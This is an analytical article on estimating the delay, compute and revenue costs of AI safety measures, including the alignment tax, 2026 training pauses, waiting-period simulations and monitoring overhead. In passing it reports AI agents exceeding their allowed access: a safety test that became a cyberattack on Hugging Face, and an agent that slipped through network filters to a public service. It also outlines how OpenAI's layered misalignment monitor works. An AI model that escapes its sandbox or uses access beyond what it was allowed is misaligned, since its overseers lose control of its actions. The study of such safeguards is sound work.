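# Estimating what an AI safety measure costs in delay, compute and revenue

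## What counts as the cost of a safety measure?

A safety measure is anything an AI developer does, or refrains from doing, to lower the chance that its AI causes harm. The developer may test a model for longer before selling it, run a second model that monitors the first, refuse some requests, limit who gets access, or stop training for a time. Each of these uses days, chips or skilled staff that the developer could have used elsewhere, or reduces the model's ability or sales. Developers weigh these losses when deciding whether to adopt a measure, as do legislators when deciding whether to require one.

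The cost of a measure is the difference between the developer's position without it and its position with it:

cost = V₀ − V₁

Here V₀ is what the developer would have had without the measure, and V₁ is what it has with the measure. Economists call V₀ the counterfactual, or the baseline. The developer can observe only V₁. If a company holds a model back for a month, its books can't show what it would have earned without the delay, so someone has to estimate V₀ from forecasts, earlier launches or similar companies.

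Government economists have long had the same problem with regulations. In its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) defines the baseline as the best assessment of how the world would evolve without the rule, and warns against confusing this with the world before the rule. Suppose a developer's quarterly revenue rises from $100 million to $110 million in the quarter it adds a filter. A before-and-after comparison shows a $10 million gain, but if revenue would have reached $118 million without the filter, the filter cost $8 million. Before-and-after comparisons can easily miss such costs in an industry that grows as fast as AI.

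The baseline also determines what to count. The EPA excludes equipment that firms had already installed and past research spending that nobody can recover. By the same logic, a developer that would have tested for two weeks anyway can attribute only four weeks of delay to a rule requiring six weeks of testing. The baseline should also describe the likely course of events, because a company that measures its delay against its most optimistic schedule will overstate the loss.

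The same choice of baseline is explicit in models of AI development. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) defines a "full speed" path on which a laboratory puts 50 percent of its computing power into making models more capable, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers, and reaches a fixed level of ability in 18 months. The delay a policy causes is the number of months later than on that path that a given ability arrives. The 18 months are an assumption, and a slower reference path would change the delay that the model assigns to the same policy.

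Researchers can get closer to observing V₀ for a single model than for a company, because a company has no counterpart without the safety measure. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares a model that has had safety training with a counterpart that has not, and counts the loss of usefulness on harmless requests as the cost. The counterpart is needed because a model that answers badly in some language may have been weak in that language from the start.

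### How a frontier model is made and sold

A safety measure can add costs at every stage of developing a frontier model, meaning one that is among the most capable of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these stages.

Staff start by collecting and cleaning an immense amount of data, mostly from the internet. Filtering out dangerous material takes labour and may also remove some useful knowledge.

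In pretraining, the model learns from this data for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A pause here delays the later stages and leaves these very expensive chips idle unless the developer finds other work for them.

Post-training turns a base model into something people can use, for example through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for desired results. This stage is labour-intensive, so extra safety training takes up staff time as well as chips. It can also lower the model's scores on unrelated tasks.

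Developers alternate this training with testing until the model meets their specifications. More testing takes more days, and when a test finds a fault, developers train the model further, which adds more days.

Before releasing a model, the developer adds an interface, tools, and filters that block harmful requests or answers. It may then release the system to its own staff, to paying customers, or to anyone who wants to download it. The developer loses sales if it restricts or delays the release.

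Inference means running the finished model. Each answer uses computing power, and models that write out long chains of reasoning use more. A monitor that reads every answer therefore adds to the computing bill for as long as the model is in use, whether by customers or by the developer's own researchers.

These activities use the same pool of chips. Gan cites a filing in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded supply. While a chip is running a safety experiment, it can't be used to serve customers or train a stronger model. The opportunity cost is what the chip would have earned in its best other use, which can be well above the electricity and rent on an invoice.

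### The alignment tax

AI researchers were calling part of this cost the alignment tax before economists took an interest. An AI system is aligned if it behaves as its makers intend, and the tax is the extra cost of an aligned system compared with one built without any effort to align it. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who described it as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

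In a 2017 essay now on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky compared two imagined projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but takes enough care to have more than a 25 percent chance of success, and the other takes every shortcut. He proposed that the careful project would need at least 50 percent more time, or two more years if that is less. He supported this with analogies such as space probes, hospital equipment and NASA software that cost 100 times the usual amount per line. None of these is a measurement of an AI project, but the comparison is the right one because the projects differ only in how much care they take.

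Christiano saw two ways to deal with the alignment tax, according to the EA Forum's entry *Alignment tax*: persuade developers to accept it, or do research that reduces it. The word "tax" can mislead, since LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* uses it to cover developers' time, extra computing power and weaker performance as well as money.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into a test in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They gave models the same problems with and without a prompt that showed a helpful, polite assistant at work. With the prompt, small models did worse on programming and the largest did somewhat better, which is a negative tax.

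Jan Leike, who worked on OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, separated three costs in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. Leike suggested that developers express it as the extra inference compute the aligned model needs to match the baseline's score. If the model has to attempt every task twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100 percent. Leike puts the tax at 40 percent for a model that needs four attempts on a tenth of all tasks, but this makes the small and typical mistake of counting the first attempt, which the baseline already includes. For tasks of equal size, the tax is 30 percent.

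A development tax is the effort and money spent on aligning a model: researchers, chips, and pay for the people who rate its answers. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that aligning InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size.

A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. GPT-3 took about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could reuse enough code and data to do it in three months, though he expected the existing techniques to be insufficient for more capable models.

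A company with no interest in safety would still have done much of the work that took those nine months, so the whole delay can't be attributed to safety. Pretrained models are hard to use, and the company would have needed a product it could sell. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size. The tax therefore depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a raw base model, the tax in time is large and the tax on usefulness is negative, because the training made the model more useful. Both figures shrink towards whatever the safety work added if the baseline is instead a model trained only to please customers, so an estimate is ambiguous unless it names its baseline.

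Most definitions of the alignment tax also leave out measures that don't change how the model itself behaves, such as a pause in training or a limit on who may use the model. Definitions differ on what to count within training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* excludes the filtering of harmful data, while *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes both the loss of general ability and the difficulty of fitting a technique into an existing training process. That difficulty should be counted, because developers can reject a technique that is cheap to run but hard to add to their process. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) warned in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that techniques with a high tax might not be adopted.

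### Four distinctions

Two people can agree on all the facts about a safety measure and still give very different estimates of its cost, usually because they answered one of the following questions differently.

A safety measure can have a one-off cost, such as building a filter, and a running cost, such as applying the filter to each request, which grows with use. For example, a filter might cost $5 million to build and add 2 percent to the inference bill. For a company that spends $100 million a year on inference, running the filter costs $2 million a year, less than half the cost of building it. If the company spends $2 billion a year, running it costs $40 million a year, eight times the cost of building it.

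The gross cost of a safety measure is what the developer gives up. The net cost subtracts the benefits that come back to the developer, such as fewer accidents, lawsuits and lost customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) includes both sides in an economic model where access to a language model makes production cheaper but every safety accident adds a cost. Companies pay for safety training data and then have fewer accidents to pay for. In this model, more safety investment never makes the AI less useful, because the companies' aim of keeping costs down has already set the balance between safety and usefulness, including the alignment tax, and extra training data only brings the AI closer to that balance. The gross cost therefore includes any usefulness given up to reach the balance, as well as spending on data.

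The cost of a safety measure depends on whose losses are counted. Private cost is the loss to the developer. Social cost is the loss to everyone together, which the EPA defines as the sum of all opportunity costs. It excludes transfers, in which money only changes hands. When a customer leaves for a rival, the developer loses the whole sale, but society loses only the amount by which the rival's product suits that customer less well. Social cost can also be larger than private cost. If a filter blocks a legitimate request and the user has nowhere else to take it, the user may lose far more than the few cents the developer would have charged.

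The cost of a safety measure depends partly on whether one developer adopts it or all of them do. Leike thought that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch so easily. A developer loses customers this way only if a rival avoids the tax. A common rule removes much of this reason for switching, but each company still pays the same amount for the extra chips and staff.

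### An example: one more month of testing

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company plans to release a new model on 1 April but delays it to run 30 more days of tests. April revenue is $420 million from the old model instead of the $500 million the new one would have brought in. The tests run on chips that the company already owns and had set aside for April's new customers. The company also pays outside testers $2 million. They find a fault, and repairing it lowers the model's score on a programming test by one point, which reduces sales by $10 million over the rest of the model's life. The delay doesn't change the release date of the company's next model.

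| Unit | Entry | Value in money |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Launch 30 days late | $80 million, at the sales lost per day |
| Compute | 5 percent of the company's chips for a month | $20 million, at rental prices |
| Staff | Outside testers | $2 million |
| Performance | One point lower on a programming test | $10 million in later sales |
| Revenue | Sales forecast without the tests, less sales with them | $90 million |

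The right-hand column adds up to $202 million, but the true loss is $92 million, made up of $90 million in sales and $2 million for the testers. The $90 million in the last row already includes the $80 million from the late launch and the $10 million from the weaker model. The $20 million for chips should also be excluded, because the company pays for them whether or not it tests, and what they would otherwise have earned is already counted in the lost April sales. If the company had rented extra chips for the tests, the $20 million would have been an added expense, and the total would have been $112 million.

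The $92 million is a gross, private figure. If the fault had a one-in-five chance of causing an incident that would cost the company $100 million, the tests saved it an expected $20 million, and the net cost is $72 million. If customers spent $60 million of the missing April revenue with rivals, the social cost excludes that money but includes whatever those customers lost by using a less suitable model.

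Double counting is easy because each row of the table is correct by itself. Days, chips and test scores often describe the same loss, and the overlap shows only once someone has converted them all into money. The EPA gives a similar warning about suppliers. If the price of a piece of equipment already covers the supplier's research, an analyst who adds the research separately counts it twice. The same is true of the outside testers' fee if it includes the cost of developing their tests. In Gan's model, extra computing power for safety comes either from customers, who lose service while new abilities arrive on schedule, or from research, which delays those abilities. An estimate that counts both lost sales and lost research for the same chip-hours therefore counts those hours twice. An analyst can avoid this by writing out the company's whole position with and without the measure, and subtracting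 only at the end.

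## How much delay does the measure cause?

A safety measure's launch delay is the number of days by which it postpones a product's release. Its capability delay is the number of days by which it postpones AI reaching a given level of ability, whether or not AI with that ability is on sale.

A safety measure can delay the current model's release, the development of the next model, or both. Suppose a developer tests a finished model for 30 days before selling it, but lets its researchers use it immediately to build the next model. Customers wait 30 days for the current model, and the next one still arrives on time. If the developer instead sells the model immediately but forbids its researchers to use it for 30 days, customers get the current model without delay, but the next one arrives later.

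annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, lists three things that a compulsory wait could block: release outside the company, use inside it, and the training of later versions. A wait that blocks only release causes a launch delay, and one that blocks only internal use mostly causes a capability delay. Blocking training can cause both, though often less of each than the length of the hold suggests, because other work goes on in the meantime.

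### Comparing launch dates

To calculate the delay, analysts have to estimate when the model would have come out without the measure, since only its actual release date is public. They can use four comparisons, each of which can give a wrong estimate.

The most direct way to estimate the delay is to compare the release date with the developer's own earlier schedule. If a company planned to release a model on 1 May and released it on 5 June, it was 35 days late. But launches slip for many reasons. If the company's last few launches slipped by 20 days on average with no new safety measure, the measure probably accounts for about 15 of the 35 days. The comparison can also understate the delay, because a schedule that already includes six weeks of safety testing won't show those weeks as delay. Outsiders often have no schedule to work from. OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August 2026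 because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the timing of the release was already unclear, so nobody outside the company could count the days lost.

A rival's release date for a similar model gives some idea of what was possible at the time. In August 2026 OpenAI had paused some training while Anthropic said that it did not need to, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) raised the possibility that their release dates would diverge. But the two companies also differ in chips, staff and starting dates, which could affect the gap between releases. An analyst can control for some of these differences by measuring how the gap changes. If a developer usually releases comparable models 20 days after its rival, and after a pause it takes 45 days, the pause accounts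 for about 25 days. This estimate will be wrong if the rival also slows down, as Anthropic did in November, or hurries its own release to take advantage of the pause.

Comparing a product's launch dates in two jurisdictions has the advantage that the model is the same. Google opened its chatbot Bard to most of the world in May 2023 but to the European Union only in July. The EU regulators' questions were about privacy, so the two-month gap doesn't measure delay from AI safety rules. Developers also launch late in some regions because of competition law, translation or a small market. The comparison also misses any delay that the regions share. If a company tests a model for six weeks before launching it anywhere, both dates move by six weeks and the gap between them stays the same.

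An analyst can also take the usual interval between the end of training and release, and count anything beyond it as delay. The result depends on which models set the usual interval. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, and said it spent six months of that time aligning the model. If a later model is released after four months of safety testing, the testing causes no delay compared with GPT-4's seven months, but appears to add three months of delay compared with a model released one month after training. The end of training is also hard to date, because post-training alternates with testing.

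### The critical path

In project planning, the critical path is the longest chain of tasks that have to be done one after another, and it determines the earliest possible finishing date. Work done in parallel with a slower task doesn't delay that date.

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March. It then needs 45 days to prepare enough chips to serve customers, 30 days for safety testing and 10 days to write documentation, and it can do all three at once. The model can launch on 15 April. Dropping the safety tests would not bring the launch forward by a single day, because the chips would still not be ready. If the company doubles the testing to 60 days, the launch moves to 30 April, which is 15 days later. For tasks that start together, the rule is:

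launch delay = days of safety work − days of the slowest other task (or zero, if the safety work finishes first)

A developer that reports "60 days of safety testing" may therefore have lost 60 days, 15 days or none.

Testing that is off the critical path can still delay the launch if it finds a fault that takes long to repair. Suppose the launch is planned for day 45. If the testers find a fault on day 25, and retraining and retesting take another 40 days, the safety work ends on day 65 and the launch slips by 20 days. The expected delay from a test therefore depends on both how long it takes to run and how often it finds something. Part of that delay may replace a worse one, if customers would otherwise have found the fault after the launch.

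Two tasks can't run in parallel if they need the same chips or the same engineers. In the example, the 30 days of testing don't delay the launch only if they take no chips or engineers away from the 45 days of preparation. If the same engineers must do one job after the other, the launch moves to day 75.

The critical path can also shift without any change in the safety work. If the company learns to prepare its chips in 20 days, the 30 days of testing become the slowest task and delay the launch by 10 days. A measure that once caused no delay can cause a significant one as a developer speeds up everything else. This is one reason to be careful with old estimates, including those from GPT-4's time.

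### From Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's strongest model of spring 2026 is a good test case. In April the company released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, to a limited group of users. In June it made Claude Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, generally available. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Axios at the June launch that the company was being "deliberately more conservative".

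The safeguards delayed the launch by about two months if they account for the whole interval between the two releases. The public could see in April that a very capable model existed but could not use it until June. However, Anthropic has historically been short of computing power and may not have been able to serve the whole public in April anyway. If chips were also short that spring, two months is only an upper bound on the delay from the safeguards.

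Suppose the general release came 60 days after the preview, and Anthropic would have had enough chips to serve everyone after 40 days. Without the safeguards, the public would have had the model on day 40, so the safeguards caused 20 days of delay. If the chips were ready only on day 60, the safeguards caused no delay. They caused the full 60 days of delay only if Anthropic could have served everyone on the day of the preview.

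Other ordinary work lowers the estimate in the same way. Anthropic may have used those weeks to make the model faster, cheaper or better at everyday tasks, and a company with no interest in safety would have done that too.

The delay also differed between customers, because those in the preview had a version of the model from April. If they would have accounted for a tenth of all use, a 60-day gap for everyone else means an average delay of 54 days, weighted by use.

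The total delay could be longer than two months, because the interval leaves out any time before April when Anthropic held back the preview itself for testing. Two months is an upper limit only on the delay between the two releases.

### What stopped in the pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work on advanced models in 2026. Each reported the length of its pause in days or weeks, but the delay it caused depends on which work stopped and which continued.

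In July, a safety test at OpenAI turned into a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume.

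OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to secure its research environments, test them for weaknesses by attacking them, and extend its monitoring, which itself uses computing power. When OpenAI published its account on 18 August, its largest planned RL run was still on hold with no end date, though smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Many jobs involving Astra were waiting to move to more secure systems, and the company was moving safety and alignment work first.

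The two weeks, then, cover only one part of the slowdown. Work that continued was delayed by less than that, and the largest run by more. 刘 (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later releases. The launch delay therefore fell on products with no public release date, which makes it very hard for an outsider to measure.

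The next pause began on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web but found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that run. It later decided to stop all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The order did not cover less capable models, or answers the most capable models gave without tools.

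OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates this pause from 20 September to 1 October, which is 11 days. Most of the work may have stopped for less time. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision to halt development came hours after a disclosure on 25 September. If so, runs other than the one in the incident lost about six days. Reuters reported the restart in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) on 23 October, so an estimate based on the dates of the news reports would be four weeks.

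The two OpenAI pauses stopped different sets of work, so their lengths shouldn't be added to get a total of 25 days. Neither figure includes any slowdown after the restart. Training resumed in October under tighter security and with no internet access. If such conditions make a 60-day run take 5 percent longer, they add three days to that run and to every later run of the same length. Condon reported that OpenAI also expects to "hit pause" again as new problems appear, so a planner should treat pauses as a recurring source of delay.

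Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In August, the company had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay.

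Whether the measure caused a six-week delay depends on when Anthropic would otherwise have started its next pretraining run, which only Anthropic knows. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post of Amodei's announcement, asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. If the next run would have started in mid-December without the new safety standard, the delay is closer to three weeks than to six. 刘 describes commenters who wondered more generally whether developers might start to cite safety when a training run is going badly, which outsiders could hardly tell from a real safety pause. No public evidence shows that either company did this.

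### Estimating capability delay

Estimating how much a pause delays capabilities requires estimating how much the lost work would have sped up later work. The most detailed public attempt is a simulation by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress.

The simulation is built around a feedback loop. Human researchers and AI systems write code and run experiments, and how much they get done depends on their numbers, their skill and the chips available. The experiments lead to better algorithms, which get more capability from the same computing power. Better algorithms and more chips produce a more capable model. That model does more of the coding and helps choose better experiments, so the next improvement comes sooner. The project calls the period in which this loop speeds up AI development "takeoff".

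To estimate a policy's effect, the forecasters run the simulation with and without it and compare the dates when AI reaches a milestone. They repeat this under many different assumptions and report the median delay.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses two milestones. The earlier is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best humans at AI research and fully automates it. The later is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can automate nearly all white-collar work.

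Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, assuming other research and development continues.

Waiting periods have a larger effect in the simulation. Anthropic has said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model themselves to estimate the delay to superintelligence, which comes later still.

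| Waiting period, kept throughout takeoff | Superhuman AI Researcher (Lifland) | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The two sets of estimates fit together well, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same model.

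The delay grows from left to right because each new model brings another wait. Each wait adds less than its full length to the delay because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose the old model lets researchers work twice as fast as they could without AI, and the new one lets them work three times as fast. In a 14-day wait they do 28 days' worth of unaided work instead of 42. Once they have the new model, they can make up the missing 14 days' worth in less than five days. In general:

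delay from one wait = length of the wait × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

Here the delay per wait is 14 × (1 − 2/3), or about 4.7 days. Three such waits add up to a delay of two weeks, and six to four weeks. A wait causes almost no delay if the new model is hardly better than the old one, but a delay nearly as long as the wait itself if the new model is ten times as fast. A waiting period therefore slows progress most when progress is fastest. Amodei wants this effect, and calls the waiting period a "control rod" for the automation of AI research.

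The same formula gives a rough check on the 2.5-day estimate for the pretraining delay. If the postponed model would have made research 50 percent faster, getting it six weeks late would set research back 14 days. A loss of 2.5 days corresponds to a speed-up of only about 6 percent. So the estimate is plausible only if the next model would have sped up research only a little, or if Anthropic can recover most of the lost time.

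It will probably recover some of the delay, because researchers go on finding better training methods during the hold, and the run that starts in January can use all of them. annawang calls this an "algorithmic overhang" and cites it as one reason for a rule that blocks the use of a new model but not its training. Developers can also improve models without a new pretraining run. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text in pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki's own list of difficulties includes advances made outside pretraining.

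Lifland cautions that these numbers are medians of wide distributions and highly uncertain. The forecasters think their figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. They "generously" assume that the 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model. A looser rule would have less effect, because if a developer can keep giving its researchers small updates that don't count as advancing the frontier, the old model never falls far behind and each wait delays the developer very little.

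The delay also depends on when the wait starts. Under annawang's proposal, a developer could register an early version of a model with an auditor and keep training it during the wait. The part of the wait that overlaps with training would then add no delay. Suppose a model becomes much more capable than its predecessor 20 days before its training ends, and the auditor accepts that version as representative of the final one. A 30-day wait starting then would hold back the finished model for only 10 days.

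The simulation also leaves out other things Anthropic did at the same time. According to a reader's comment under StanislavKrym's post, Amodei's essay describes moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety. This could easily cause a delay of more than two or three days, because it slows research that the simulation assumes will continue.

Nobody can test these estimates against events yet, because AI has not reached either milestone and no developer has kept a waiting period through a takeoff. The exact medians deserve little weight. The ranking is more reliable because it follows from how the measures work. Postponing one training run while research continues sets capabilities back less than repeating a waiting period for every new model.

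### Why six weeks can be both large and small

Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial" and compares them with the gaps between competitors. He writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic leads its closest rival by three months, six weeks is almost half of that lead. It is between an eighth and a quarter of a 6 to 12 month lead over Chinese models.

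Amodei's claim is about Anthropic's position relative to its rivals around the time of its next model, while Lifland's is about when dangerous capabilities arrive. Releasing a model six weeks late gives competitors six weeks to win customers with something better, even if it delays the first fully automated AI researcher by only three days.

But they are not completely independent. Anthropic loses six weeks of its lead only if the next model's whole schedule slips by six weeks. If it recovers most of the time through better methods, as the simulation suggests, the loss of lead is also temporary, and Amodei's description fits the first months of 2027 much better than the years after. The launch delay could also be shorter than six weeks if pretraining was not on the critical path, for example because the chips to serve the new model would not have been ready in time anyway.

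Amodei's measure also depends on what rivals do. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post argued that OpenAI's own safety problems had slowed it by about the same amount that autumn. The documented pauses were shorter, at two weeks and 11 days, although the hold on the largest RL run may have lasted longer. Whatever time OpenAI lost offsets part of Anthropic's loss, so the change in the lead is smaller than six weeks. The capability delay grows, however, because the next level of ability arrives even later when both companies slow down.

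A short delay makes a measure more attractive to its developer, but people who want AI to develop more slowly see it as a weakness, because for them capability delay is the purpose of the measure. Lifland, who thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, regards two to three days as too little. Gould and Bostock make a similar objection to the waiting period. They find that a 60-day wait would gain about four months, whereas Amodei has argued that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

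### Converting days into capability

A delay in days is easier to judge when converted into a difference in ability. One way to do this is with the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days, and that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

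If a measure moves the whole curve of progress back by *d* days, the time horizon on any given date is lower by this share:

share lost = 1 − 2^(−d/110)

For a full six-week shift, *d* is 42 and the share lost is about 23 percent. The table applies the formula to other delays, using 27 hours as the horizon without any delay.

| Shift of the whole curve | Time horizon lower by | Horizon instead of 27 hours |
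|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days (Lifland's median for the pretraining delay) | 1.6 percent | 26.6 hours |
| 11 days (length of OpenAI's September pause) | 7 percent | 25.2 hours |
| 14 days (length of OpenAI's RL pause) | 8 percent | 24.7 hours |
| 42 days (length of Anthropic's pretraining delay) | 23 percent | 20.7 hours |

The first and last rows describe the same decision by Anthropic. The last row would be correct if all progress had stopped for six weeks, and the first if other research made up for nearly all of the lost time. Like the last row, the OpenAI rows are upper limits if each pause lasted as long as stated, because neither pause stopped all progress.

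The result depends heavily on the doubling time. A six-week shift would lower the time horizon by 13 percent if the doubling time were seven months, and by 38 percent if it were two months. A pause of fixed length therefore reduces ability more when progress is faster. For the same reason, the formula is a poor guide to the later milestones in the AI Futures Project's simulation, where progress would be much faster than today.

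A time horizon measures only one kind of ability, so a model with a 23 percent shorter horizon is not 23 percent less useful. Most customers give their models tasks that take far less than 20 hours, and for them the loss could be close to zero. A company that wants to hand over a whole day's programming at once might notice the loss immediately.

Progress also reaches customers in steps, as new models are released, rather than as a smooth curve. If a model with twice the time horizon of its predecessor comes out six weeks late, then for those six weeks customers have half the time horizon they would otherwise have had, and they lose nothing before or after.

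## How much computing power and staff time does the measure use?

A safety measure that delays no releases can still be expensive because it uses chips and staff time. Developers usually report the computing part as an overhead, the extra computing power as a percentage of the work the measure covers. To turn that percentage into a cost, an analyst needs to know which work the measure covers, how much computation it adds, and what the chips would otherwise have done.

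### Compute accounting

An estimate of the computing power a measure uses starts with a list of the workloads it covers. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI extended the monitoring of its own models. The new system covers all RL training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the stronger Astra, it also covers all other inference with tools. It does not cover pretraining or answers Astra gives without tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* described the system as covering all of Astra's inference, which would take more computing power to monitor.

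The best source for the extra computation a measure uses is the developer's own log of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). Without that log, an analyst can estimate the figure from the amount of text processed. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for a filter on Anthropic's chatbot in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They took a random sample of real queries and applied an estimated cost to each token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. They also assumed an efficient implementation, in which the filter stores its work on repeated text instead of redoing it. The actual cost may therefore be higher than their estimate.

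A measure's computing overhead, expressed as a percentage, depends on what it is compared with. If a monitor uses 2,000 chip-hours a day to check work that takes 10,000, its overhead is 20 percent of that work. If the company uses 100,000 chip-hours a day in total, the same monitor adds 2 percent to the total.

An estimate for an RL run should treat inference and training separately. The model first makes many attempts at a task, which is inference, and the training software then adjusts the model according to the results. If the attempts take 60 percent of the run's chip-hours, a 20 percent overhead on inference adds 12 percent to the run's total.

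The last step is to price the chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and a measure uses the equivalent of 6,000 of them. If the company can rent replacements at an assumed $3 an hour, it can continue all its other work, and the measure costs about $158 million a year. If no more chips are available, the measure should be priced at its opportunity cost, which is the value of the work the company gives up. At an assumed $6 per chip-hour, that is about $315 million a year. A sensible company gives up its least valuable work first, so using average revenue per chip overstates the loss.

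### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", and says the figure varies substantially between workloads. The system works in stages to limit this compute. Detectors that need little compute inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that need more. The investigators examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards.

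OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that the system had by October: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Human responders come after these.

The cost of a two-stage monitor follows a simple formula, which also works for longer chains if the later stages are treated as one:

overhead = s + f × e

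Here *s* is the computing power used by the initial screen, *f* is the share of work that the screen passes on for investigation, and *e* is the computing power used by an investigation. Both *s* and *e* are measured relative to the work being monitored. If *s* is close to zero, an overhead of 20 percent could mean that the screen passes on 5 percent of the work and that investigating a case takes four times as much computing power as the original activity. It could also mean that the screen passes on 20 percent and an investigation takes as much as the original activity. In either case, the developer can reduce the overhead by raising fewer false alarms or by using an investigator that needs less computing power.

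The monitor adds 20 units of computing to every 100 units of the work it monitors, so the 20 percent is not a share of the company's total computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* gave the right denominator but then described the overhead as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. Even on a cluster that ran only monitored inference, the monitor would use a sixth of the chips, or 20 units out of every 120.

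The share of the whole company's computing power is smaller still, but The Next Web notes that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total it monitors. Suppose the share is 30 percent. This is purely an assumption, chosen to show the calculation:

30% × 20% = 6% of the company's computing power

The share has probably risen since August. A spokesperson said then that the cost came from internal research and that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for running language models, OpenAI has since added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all of Astra's tool-using inference outside the company, which again takes significant computing power. The overhead on customers' traffic could differ from the 20 percent on research.

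### Converting compute into days

A developer whose stock of chips is growing can express an overhead as the time it takes to grow by the same amount:

days = 365 × ln(1 + overhead) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

If a measure's overhead is 6 percent of the total, the company needs 6 percent more chips to do the same work as before. If available computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the company will have those chips about 23 days later (365 × ln(1.06) / ln(2.5), where ln is the natural logarithm).

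| Assumed share of compute monitored | Overhead on the total | Days of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2 percent | 8 |
| 30 percent | 6 percent | 23 |
| 60 percent | 12 percent | 45 |
| 100 percent | 20 percent | 73 |

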